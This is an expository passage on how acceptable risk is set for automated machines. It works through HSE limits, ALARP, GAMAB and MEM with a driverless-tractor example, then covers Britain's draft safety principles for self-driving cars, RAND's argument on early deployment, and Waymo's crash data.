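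Weeks after Waymo promised a donation to an animal rights group, another of its cars hit a dog, whose owners later had it put down. The No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counts at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals since mid-2021, with five deaths. It is hard to know whether that is a high number, because human drivers seldom report hitting a cat and there is no good figure for comparison.

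People who judge these deaths without reference to the standards tend to see them as harm. The OECD's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Kills Beloved San Francisco Bodega Cat* (2025), an entry in an incident database, treats the cat's death as harm, although ISO 26262 does not. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. Competition may do more than the standards to change what cars are built to detect. In *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, Price (2026) reports that by October 2026 Musk was using that phrase while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night.

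### Severity scales

After choosing the harms, the maker has to grade them by severity. MIL-STD-882E does this with four categories. A mishap is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if the loss could reach $1 million and marginal if it could reach $100,000, or if it could cause a corresponding level of injury or environmental damage. Anything smaller is negligible. If sheep are worth $200 each, an accident in which the tractor killed 499 of them would still be negligible. These thresholds suit warships better than farms, but the standard allows a programme to use others with formal approval. Khlaaf recommends the standard as a basis for AI risk frameworks and adapts its categories to language models, rating biased output as "critical" if it could injure several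 people physically or mentally.

A maker can also convert every harm into money. British transport planners value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, and the US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. Suppose the tractor kills two sheep a year at £150 each and breaks a £600 fence every other year. It also strikes about 0.0105 walkers a year, nearly all of them people who have fallen in the grass. If every strike is fatal, the yearly harm is about £21,000 for walkers, £300 for sheep and £300 for fences.

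A common scale shows where safety money does the most good, which here is plainly in protecting fallen walkers. It also exposes trade-offs that people otherwise make without noticing. But it permits some trades that most people would reject. For example, the maker might retrain the detector on thousands of extra pictures of sheep, which halves losses of sheep and fences and saves £300 a year. However, the detector then misclassifies a few more crouching children as sheep, and the tractor slows for sheep rather than stopping, because they usually move away. If this adds one death every 10,000 years, it costs £200 a year, and the retraining counts as a £100 improvement on the common scale.

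Separate limits for each kind of harm would block that change, because fewer sheep deaths could not offset the higher risk to walkers. Separate limits are also easier to explain to a parish council, but they give no guidance on how much it is reasonable to spend on preventing a harm. A limit of one dead sheep a year could force a farmer to spend £5,000 a year to save a £150 animal.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a third approach in 2017 and ranked the harms. When an accident is unavoidable, human life comes first, and the car must accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. Germany wrote the priority of human life into its road traffic law in 2021. The rule works well for a car that must hit either a dog or a cyclist. It is less helpful when the harms differ in likelihood. Taken literally, it would require a car to kill twenty sheep for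 certain to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of bruising a walker.

For the tractor, the most defensible choice seems to be to rate harm to people, animals and property on separate scales, give priority to people, and use money to check proportion within the property column. The thresholds in the table below are illustrative.

| Severity | Walkers | Sheep and dogs | Fences and other property |
|---|---|---|---|
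| High | Death or permanent disability | Several animals killed, or one left injured without anyone knowing | Damage above £5,000 |
| Medium | Injury that needs hospital treatment | One animal killed, or injured with an immediate alert to the farmer | Damage from £500 to £5,000 |
| Low | Bruises, or a minor fall while getting out of the way | Animals frightened but unhurt | Damage below £500 |

Each column needs its own limit on how often such events may happen, because putting a dead sheep and a hospital stay in the same row does not make them equivalent. The sheep column also adds engineering work that a standard limited to people would not require. The maker must measure how often the detector misses sheep and lambs, and the tractor needs a way to detect that it has hit one and alert the farmer. A broken fence may belong in two columns, because sheep that escape through the gap onto a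 road can cause a crash. The damage to the fence is minor, but the harm to a motorist could be severe, and even ISO 12100 would count that harm.

### Whose risk counts

The total number of people harmed can fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose 1,000 ordinary tractors, each with a driver, work on hillsides. In a year, 12 drivers die or are seriously injured when their tractors roll over, and the tractors strike 2 walkers. If 1,000 driverless tractors replace them, no drivers are harmed, but the tractors strike about 10 walkers a year. The total falls from 14 to about 10, while the risk to walkers rises about fivefold.

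Whether that is acceptable depends partly on who the people are. The driver was trained and paid, and could refuse to work on a steep bank. The farmer benefits from the new machine. Walkers get nothing from it and may not know that it has no driver. With medical devices, by contrast, the patient who bears most of the risk usually also receives the benefit. The German commission held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. It also demanded a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than with human drivers, but this would not by itself protect the walkers. Britain has a separate rule against shifting risk between groups of road users.

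Robotaxis raise the same concern. Waymo's data show far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, but *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency responses. Close calls are not injuries, and without a rate for human drivers they don't show that pedestrians are worse off. They are still a reason to publish separate figures for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Children may need their own figure too, since federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo hit a child outside a primary school, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

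The figure for walkers also combines people who face different risks. The driverless tractors strike ten walkers a year, nearly all of whom have already fallen and are lying below the scanner's beam. People who have fallen are more likely than other walkers to be old or ill. Fit adults who stay upright are safer with the new tractors, which strike about one of them a year across the whole fleet, compared with at most two for the old tractors. A maker that reported only the figure for all walkers would hide both the danger to people who have fallen and the improvement for fit adults who stay upright.

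## Setting a numerical limit on risk

The tractor's maker has graded the harms to walkers, animals and property, but it still needs a limit on how often each may happen. For deaths, British industry mostly uses limits from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator. HSE's framework has an upper limit on risk, a lower level beneath which HSE rarely asks for further reductions, and a rule about cost for risks in between.

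### Three kinds of criterion

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts the criteria that regulators use into three pure kinds and finds a fault in each.

An equity-based criterion gives everybody the same right to protection. In practice, it limits the risk anyone may be exposed to, whatever the benefits. HSE objects that regulators then tend to base decisions on worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. As a result, they overestimate the risk, alarm the public and may impose costs out of proportion to the safety gained.

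A utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with the value of the harm it prevents. It sets no upper limit on individual risk, so a few people could face a very high risk because protecting them is expensive. It also does not account for people who consider some hazards morally unacceptable whatever the cost of preventing them.

A technology-based criterion requires everyone to use state-of-the-art controls. HSE points out that furniture makers would then have to keep their workshops as clean as medicine factories.

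HSE combines the equity, utility and technology criteria in a triangle with three regions. At the top, the risk is unacceptable, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle, the risk is tolerable as long as somebody assesses it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. At the bottom, the risk is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually press for further reduction, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable measures still applies. Equity therefore sets the upper boundary, and utility mostly determines what is required below it. Technology matters in all three regions because HSE expects established good practice whatever the estimated risk.

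### The limits and their origin

HSE sets numerical boundaries only for the risk of death. The upper limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The broadly acceptable region lies below 1 in a million a year for both groups.

These figures come from the nuclear industry. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE did so in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which it revised in 1992. The document compares risks that people already ran. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carried a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. For high-risk groups in industries such as mining the figure was 1 in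 1,000, for gas fires and explosions at home 1 in a million, and for lightning 1 in 10 million.

HSE based the limits on the risks people in Britain lived with in the 1980s rather than on a theory of what people ought to accept. The limit for the public is also a judgement, which HSE set ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The lowest figure, 1 in a million a year, has the best support. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year, and an extra 1 in a million raises that risk by a ten-thousandth.

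HSE acknowledges that the upper limits rarely affect decisions. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry and 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both were already well below the limit, so it would put little pressure on a tractor maker to reduce risk further.

The result depends heavily on whose risk the maker compares with the limit. The tractor strikes about 0.0105 walkers a year. Averaged over a county of 500,000 people, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 48 million each, but this understates the risk to walkers because most of those people never go near the field. HSE therefore has assessors consider a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, often the person most exposed to it. HSE also describes how an employer could keep each worker's exposure short by dismissing and replacing workers, and using a hypothetical person prevents this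 from lowering the assessed risk.

### Accidents that kill many people

Individual risk does not show how many people a single accident could kill. If one explosion would kill all fifty residents of a street, each resident's risk is the same as if each faced a separate accident of the same likelihood. Under a separate HSE criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds once in 5,000 years.

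This figure has a political origin as well. It comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, explain how HSE later extended the single point to other death tolls, using a line with a slope of −1 on a logarithmic graph. If F is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, the line is

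F = 0.01 ÷ N

so the limit is once in 1,000 years for ten deaths and once in 10,000 years for a hundred. The broadly acceptable region starts a hundred times lower.

HSE wrote its criterion for single events at major industrial sites. It hardly affects a tractor, which will seldom hit more than one or two people at once. However, a software fault that 1,000 tractors share could kill several walkers in different fields on the same sunny evening, and the criterion would not cover these deaths because they are separate events.

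### As low as reasonably practicable

Below the upper limit, the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies. Its meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. HSE explains that the Court of Appeal required the owner to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could refuse a measure only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". A measure is therefore still compulsory if the money, time and trouble only somewhat outweigh the risk it averts.

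HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples of weighing cost against risk. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Most employers don't need to make this comparison themselves, because they can follow good practice that HSE already recognises. New technology may have no recognised good practice, so employers such as makers of learned detectors have to compare cost and risk from first principles.

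The test for a measure is

net cost ÷ value of the harm prevented > disproportion factor

and if this is true, the maker may leave the measure out. HSE has no formula for the factor, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Practice elsewhere varies more. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review for the British rail regulator and the track owner Network Rail, lists a factor of 3 for British high-speed rail, 3 to 8 for a Canadian railway, and 1 to 100 for one energy company.

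The value of the harm prevented depends mainly on the value of preventing a fatality. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for costs such as lost output. The value reflects what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. When it was £1 million, HSE explained that it meant an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At the 2025 value, that would be about £23.

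Some organisations vary the value with the victim's situation. An Irish railway body in Arup's review triples it for accidents where the operator has the main duty of care and halves it for people acting illegally. If the tractor's maker did the same, the value for a walker on the footpath could be six times that for a trespasser in the next field.

The calculated value of preventing a rare disaster is surprisingly low. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's remaining 25 years is worth only £9,283 at 2003 values. Even if that figure is multiplied by 10, the company would have to spend no more than about £93,000.

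### GAMAB and MEM

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes two alternatives to ALARP. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new system to carry no more total risk than the existing system it resembles:

risk of new system ≤ risk of existing system

If trains with drivers on a line cause two deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, driverless trains on that line may cause at most two. Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers follow similar logic.

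GAMAB can be applied without debating the value of life, but only where there is a comparable system with good records. The word "overall" also allows trade-offs. In the earlier comparison of 1,000 tractors, replacing the drivers reduced the total harm but put walkers at greater risk. The driverless tractors would therefore pass a GAMAB test if everybody is counted, but fail if only walkers are.

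The German principle MEM, for minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which is that of children between about 5 and 15. EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. It then assumes that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems and allows each of them a twentieth of the rate:

0.0002 ÷ 20 = 0.00001, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year

Ten times that rate is allowable for serious injuries and a hundred times for minor ones.

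MEM produces a definite number without a reference system, but both of its inputs are open to challenge. Children have become safer, and HSE gives the yearly risk of death in 1999 as 1 in 6,907 for British boys aged 5 to 14 and 1 in 8,696 for girls. Those figures would lower the limit by a third, to about 6.5 in a million. The figure of twenty systems is little more than a convention, and most people now probably depend on many more. Unlike ALARP, neither GAMAB nor MEM requires anyone to reduce risk below the limit when that would be cheap.

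### The tractor's limit

The maker adopts 1 in a million a year as the limit for the most exposed walker. This is a hundred times stricter than HSE's upper limit for the public, because walkers gain nothing from the mowing and the machine is still being designed. HSE is also stricter about unbuilt projects, because they cost less to change. For example, it advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where the risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year.

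Suppose the most exposed walker is a villager who takes a dog across the field most days and steps into the tractor's path ten times a year. For each of these close encounters the limit is

0.000001 ÷ 10 = 0.0000001, or 1 death in 10 million encounters.

The present design falls far short of this. It strikes the walker in about 0.0105% of encounters, or roughly 1 in 10,000. If every strike is fatal, the villager's risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a thousand times the maker's limit and ten times HSE's upper limit for the public. HSE considers a risk above its upper limit intolerable and does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for it.

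The maker considers adding a £2,000 thermal camera. Assume it detects nine out of ten of the people the tractor would otherwise hit, including those lying in the grass. It would then prevent about 0.0095 deaths a year, a benefit worth roughly £21,000, which would match the camera's price in about five weeks. But the villager's risk would still be about 1 in 10,000 a year, so the maker needs other measures whether or not it fits the camera.

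The decision is harder for a tractor that already meets the limit. Suppose a second scanner at ankle height and a lower speed near the path have reduced the risk to 1 in 10 million per encounter. Even if the camera removed all of the remaining risk, its benefit over ten years would be

100 encounters × 0.0000001 × £2,264,000 × 10 years = £226.

This leaves out discounting, as HSE's chemical plant example does. The camera costs almost nine times as much as it is worth. With a disproportion factor of 2 for a low risk to the public, the farmer could reasonably refuse it.

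The sheep change this result, but only through their price. The tractor kills two a year, worth £150 each, and the camera might save one of them, or £1,500 over ten years. HSE subtracts avoided damage from the cost of the measure rather than counting it as a safety benefit. The net cost is then £500, about 2.2 times the benefit. This is still above 2, but HSE warns that the inputs to such sums can be out by a factor of three or more, so a narrow result is a weak reason to refuse, and the farmer should probably buy the camera.

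Arup found that Network Rail's tool for level crossings added savings to the safety benefits instead of subtracting them from the cost. This method would give a clearer answer for the camera, a ratio of £2,000 ÷ (£226 + £1,500), or about 1.2, which is well below 2. In effect, it multiplies the price of a sheep by the disproportion factor, which exists to favour human safety. Network Rail has since developed a tool closer to the rail industry's guidance, which is to subtract savings from the cost, as HSE does.

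The calculation also depends on who owns the sheep, because HSE counts only the costs and savings of the duty holder, the person or company legally required to control the risk. A farmer who owns the flock can subtract the £1,500. If a neighbour owns it, the farmer saves only compensation payments, which don't count because HSE's 2001 text excludes savings on civil damages. The maker owns no sheep, so it can't subtract the £1,500 either. On a strict reading, the same camera could therefore be reasonably practicable for one farmer and grossly disproportionate for another farmer or for the maker, although the danger to walkers is identical.

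### How people misuse the figures

Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, report that companies often misapply HSE's figures. HSE's limits for an individual cover all the hazards a person faces from an operation, but companies use them for a single type of accident. If the villager's walk crosses five fields, and the maker of the tractor in each field allows it to pose the full 1 in 10,000 risk, the villager's total risk is five times the limit.

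Companies also confuse the risk to one person with the risk to a group. Comparing the 0.0105 deaths a year among all walkers with the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 would make the tractor look a hundred times too dangerous, when the risk to the most exposed walker is ten times the limit. Other companies divide the individual limit by the number of people at risk, although one person's risk doesn't depend on how many others share it. These errors can leave people unprotected or make a company buy safety equipment it doesn't need.

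HSE replies that it never meant the figures as a standard for companies. Its 2001 text explains how HSE itself makes decisions and describes the limits as guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". HSE welcomed companies copying its approach, provided they allowed for the difference between their situation and a regulator's.

That fairly answers anyone who blames HSE for the errors, but it understates the authority of the numbers. Stanley and colleagues note that HSE has published no other criteria for individual risk, and that chemical sites with their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict, so in practice the guidelines work as limits. Stanley and colleagues propose keeping the figures but deriving a separate target for each type of accident, stating whose risk it covers. The tractor's limit per encounter is a simple target of this kind, and the maker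 needs one before it can choose an integrity level for the detector.

### When makers set their own criteria

The draft EU standard prEN 18228 requires providers of high-risk AI to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. In the text from iTeh Standards, management's responsibilities include a policy for establishing the criteria. The provider then uses separate processes to set criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk. Both are necessary because a tractor could have twenty risks that are each acceptable and still be too dangerous in total. Annexes cover the objective evidence behind the criteria and the criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The provider must also consider the state of the art, which in the draft means generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research.

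Leaving the level open makes sense for several reasons. The AI Act covers infusion pumps, lifts and software that ranks job applicants, and a limit in deaths per year is meaningless for the ranking software. The maker usually knows the product's hazards better than a standards committee does. Medical device makers already work this way, because ISO 14971 also requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels.

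The obvious objection is that makers will be assessing their own systems. "Objective" criteria can still be very lenient, as the published ones are when applied to the tractor.

| Criterion | Highest yearly risk for the most exposed walker | Highest risk per encounter | Present design (about 1 in 1,000 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 times too high |
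| MEM | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 times too high |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times too high |
| GAMAB, counting everybody | None | None | Passes |

A maker whose improved tractor had reached a risk of 1 in 50,000 could pass by choosing the upper limit set by HSE, a respected source, although the tractor would fail under MEM. Under GAMAB, the maker would not have needed to improve the tractor.

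Experience in the chemical industry supports the objection. Companies there must set their own criteria, and Stanley and colleagues find that these are often poorly justified and sometimes wrong. They are consultants who sell help with such criteria, so they have an interest in saying this, but they cite a similar finding by HSE from 2009. An outside assessor can challenge a weak criterion but has difficulty rejecting it when the standard contains no number to compare it with. If the maker declares conformity itself, the product may go on sale without anyone else checking the criterion.

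A standard that has to cover so many products should still leave the level to the maker, but the maker should not choose it after seeing the results. The tractor's maker should record its limit, whom the limit protects and why it rejected looser alternatives before it measures how often the detector misses anyone. Standards for particular products could go further and set a figure, because a committee that deals only with field machinery, for example, knows who is likely to be walking in the fields.

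## Setting the limit by comparison with human drivers

The tractor's maker had to use general figures for tolerable risk because nobody keeps good records of how safely people mow hillside fields. Regulators of automated cars can use records of human driving instead. People in Britain drive more than 300 billion miles a year and the police record many of their crashes, so a regulator can require an automated car to be at least as safe as human drivers. But it first has to decide which drivers to compare the car with, since they range from driving instructors to people who text on the motorway.

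### Three candidate standards

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, reviewed the law on automated vehicles between 2018 and 2022. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's transport ministry, lists the three standards they put forward. An automated vehicle could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
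- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver.

Suppose average drivers have 1.0 crashes per million miles, careful and competent drivers have 0.7, and an automated system has 0.8. The system would meet a limit based on average drivers but not one based on careful and competent drivers.

The two benchmarks differ because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers cover four-fifths of all miles at a rate of 0.7, the remaining fifth must have a rate of 2.2 for the average to be 1.0. The system would prevent many crashes if it replaced these higher-risk drivers, but would cause a few more crashes if it mostly replaced sober professional taxi drivers.

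The fault-accident standard allows no crashes that the system causes, so a system that caused only 0.05 crashes per million miles would fail. The standard does not count crashes blamed on other drivers, so a car that often braked for no reason could pass, because the law usually blames the driver who runs into the car in front.

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The Commissions therefore recommended that legislation require the transport minister to publish a standard.

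### The British choice

In 2022 the government proposed the careful and competent driver as the safety standard for self-driving vehicles, and 56% of respondents were in favour, with 39% against. British courts already used this standard for human drivers. Driving is careless if it falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. However, courts apply the test to a particular instance of driving, and nobody had used it to assess a fleet.

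Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2024) shows that Parliament left open what "as safe as a careful and competent driver" meant. An MP doubted that automated vehicles could recognise a blind pedestrian and anticipate how that person would move. The minister, Anthony Browne, agreed that they probably could not yet do so, and said that a detailed consultation would establish what the standard meant.

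The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The system in the example fails the first aim, and whether it meets the second depends on whose driving it replaces. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle as self-driving until the statement is in force.

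The Act permits a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The government's draft, published on 17 June 2026, sets it at equivalent, the lowest level allowed. The Department for Transport argues that this is already better than average driving and that nobody has defined a higher standard. When it asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, people listed many of the same behaviours they had listed for careful driving. The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving also use a competent and careful human as their benchmark, so a stricter British rule would add requirements for developers and delay the vehicles.

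### Behaviours instead of a number

The government decided to write the standard as a description of behaviours. It had also considered a numerical standard, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers.

Its main reason was a shortage of data. RoSPA's *Automated vehicles* (2025), a submission from a British accident-prevention charity, cites official figures of 135,480 road casualties in 2023, including 1,624 deaths. Traffic that year came to about 334 billion vehicle miles, so there was one casualty for every 2.5 million miles and one death for every 206 million. A pilot with 20 cars, each driven 30,000 miles a year, would cover 600,000 miles annually. At the average rate for human drivers, that distance would produce about 0.24 casualties, so a year without injuries would provide almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

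The benchmark is also uncertain. Crash rates differ between types of road, and local comparisons are unreliable because some police forces have problems collecting data. The minister also has to decide about a vehicle before it has driven enough miles to produce crash statistics.

Driving behaviour can be examined early, in simulation, on a test track and in supervised trials. People also naturally think of good driving in terms of behaviour. Participants in the government's public workshops described careful driving by what drivers do, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. Britain's driving-test agency has worked with its vehicle-approval agency to adapt the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training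 programme for driving examiners.

This approach depends on the Department for Transport's stated assumption that if a vehicle behaves like careful and competent drivers, automated vehicles as a group will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible for people, because someone who handles varied traffic well in a forty-minute driving test can usually cope with situations the test did not include. It is less plausible for an ML component, which can drive smoothly for months and then misread something a learner driver would understand. For example, the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses in 2025 would probably have done well in a driving test without a school bus.

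Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence suggested assessing vehicles in two stages instead. According to the ministry's summary, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), they proposed judging design, testing and safety engineering before deployment, then comparing crash rates with those of human drivers as data accumulates. The Act partly provides for this later comparison by requiring the minister to report every year on whether the authorised fleet is meeting the two aims.

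### The ten principles

The draft says that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks
2. stay under control at all times, even when conditions change quickly
3. predict and detect hazards, and respond before they become dangerous
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal their intentions
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
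7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory in which they operate.

Most of these would suit a human learner. The ninth applies to machines, and a car violates it by driving into floodwater it cannot cross. The tenth contains the draft's only rule about statistics. Any comparison with human drivers must use data from comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers must be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. A developer therefore can't satisfy it by showing that its cars crash less often than the average motorist in Arizona.

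The sixth principle is weaker than the government's explanation of it. The consultation paper says that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the draft principle forbids only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. It doesn't explain what a proportionate increase would be. The principles don't mention animals, although one respondent to the call for evidence wondered whether the fairness principle should cover them.

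### Too low, too high or too vague

RoSPA wants the careful and competent driver to be "a floor, not a ceiling", because even good drivers have lapses of attention and automated systems should not. Several others told the government that the standard implied accepting the present number of deaths. Suggestions included requiring vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers, and requiring them to react faster than the 1.6 seconds that courts consider reasonable for a person. CIHT (2026), the professional body for highway and transport engineers, told the government in August that the vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries.

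Developers would bear the cost of a higher standard. The Department for Transport reports that some respondents expected longer checks, more expensive monitoring and fewer companies entering the market. In the consultation on the 2022 proposal, some people had doubted that automated vehicles could match even a careful and competent driver. A very strict standard could also make cars so cautious that other drivers become impatient and take risks around them.

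The criticism that the standard is vague is harder to answer. Browne had promised that consultation would settle its meaning, but the Department for Transport concedes that no clear definition emerged from its call for evidence. Some respondents pointed out that case law contains no absolute standard either. The draft replaces one undefined phrase with several narrower ones, such as "safe margins" and "timely" action, and an assessor still has to decide how many metres or seconds those are. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but says it needs clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The industry would have to meet those metrics, so its request for them is a fairly strong sign that the text is too vague to design against.

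The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government does not appear to have published its response by early December. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and the transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring the vehicles once they were in use. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports that the Institute of the Motor Industry also complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. A badly aligned camera could make a car less safe than it was shown to be at authorisation. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK Government consults on safety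 principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

### Positive risk balance and its gaps

The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, is a version of positive risk balance, the German ethics commission's demand for less harm overall than with human drivers. The rule is appealing because fewer people die if it is met, and it requires no theory of what a good driver is. But the result depends on what the comparison includes. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year at the average rate of 1.0 crashes per million miles, which makes 100 crashes. Automated taxis with a rate of 0.8 would reduce that to 80 if they replaced all of those miles. If the taxis are so cheap that people leave the bus and travel 150 million miles by car, there will be 120 crashes, even though each mile is safer. CIHT warns that automated vehicles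 could increase traffic and draw passengers away from public transport.

An average can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another, as with the driverless tractors that spared drivers but struck more walkers. On the road, the extra risk could fall on pedestrians. For this reason, many respondents to the call for evidence wanted incident data for each type of road user. They also worried about smaller groups within those types. A detector might miss children because they are short, or fail to recognise someone who uses a wheelchair, and neither failure would change the overall figure for pedestrians very much.

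Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a main author of the UL 4600 standard, argues that a computer driver should owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, even when every group is safer on average. A motorist who speeds through a red light after thirty years without a crash has still committed an offence, and a court will not acquit her because of her record. On this view, a company whose cars save lives overall is still at fault if one of them drives in a way that would be negligent in a person.

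Waymo's cars hit nobody in the school bus incidents, so a count of crashes would leave the incidents out. But the cars received twelve citations, and they fell short of the standard of a careful and competent driver at least twelve times. The British draft can deal with such cases because its principles concern conduct and the regulator may consult them when deciding on sanctions after an incident.

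Koopman's argument doesn't require regulators to withdraw a car for every error that no sober person would make. They can demand a repair, fine the company or restrict where the cars drive, while leaving a safer-than-average fleet on the road. This answers the objection that, because machines make different mistakes from people, withdrawing a car for such errors might remove one that prevents far more ordinary crashes than it causes strange ones.

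### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known case against requiring automated cars to be much safer than human drivers before they are allowed on the road. Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths in the United States under different rules. One rule allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while others required them to be 75% or 90% safer. The 10% rule saved more lives in nearly all of the futures they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The early cars prevented some crashes straight away, and driving experience helped developers to improve them sooner.

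Suppose automated cars with 0.8 times the crash rate of human drivers took over a tenth of all driving in Britain, and that deaths fell in proportion. That tenth accounts for about 162 of the 1,624 yearly road deaths, so the cars would save about 32 lives a year. Waiting ten years for a nearly perfect car would mean about 320 more deaths, and more still if the early cars would have improved in the meantime. The government makes a milder form of this argument when it says that a standard above "careful and competent" would delay the safety benefits.

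The argument is strong if the regulator knows that the rate is 0.8. Before admission it usually doesn't, and a small improvement takes far more driving to demonstrate than a large one. If the true rate were 1.2, the cars would add 32 deaths a year until someone noticed. RAND's model also assumes that the public would tolerate the early deaths. A few shocking crashes could lead to a ban, and the permissive rule would then have delayed the better cars. The case for early admission therefore depends on close monitoring and a regulator that can reverse its decision quickly. It gives regulators a reason not to demand near-perfection, but little reason to accept a car whose developer cannot show that it is safer than the drivers it replaces.

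### Waymo's record

Waymo has the most evidence on whether an automated car can be safer than human drivers. Its researchers compared the crashes the company had reported to the federal regulator with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates, such as Phoenix and San Francisco. They adjusted the human figures to account for injury crashes that aren't reported to the police and for Waymo's cars spending more of their time in busier districts. They counted crashes regardless of who was to blame.

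The Department for Transport cites results from 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. These separate figures partly address the worry that automated driving shifts risk from some road users to others, at least for injuries.

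The consultation paper gives no margins of error, but the figure for serious injuries is based on only two crashes, compared with about 13 predicted by the benchmark. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true reductions reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 39% to 99%. The cars were therefore very probably safer than the average driver, but the study could not show precisely by how much. Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, still show a reduction of about 90%, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance.

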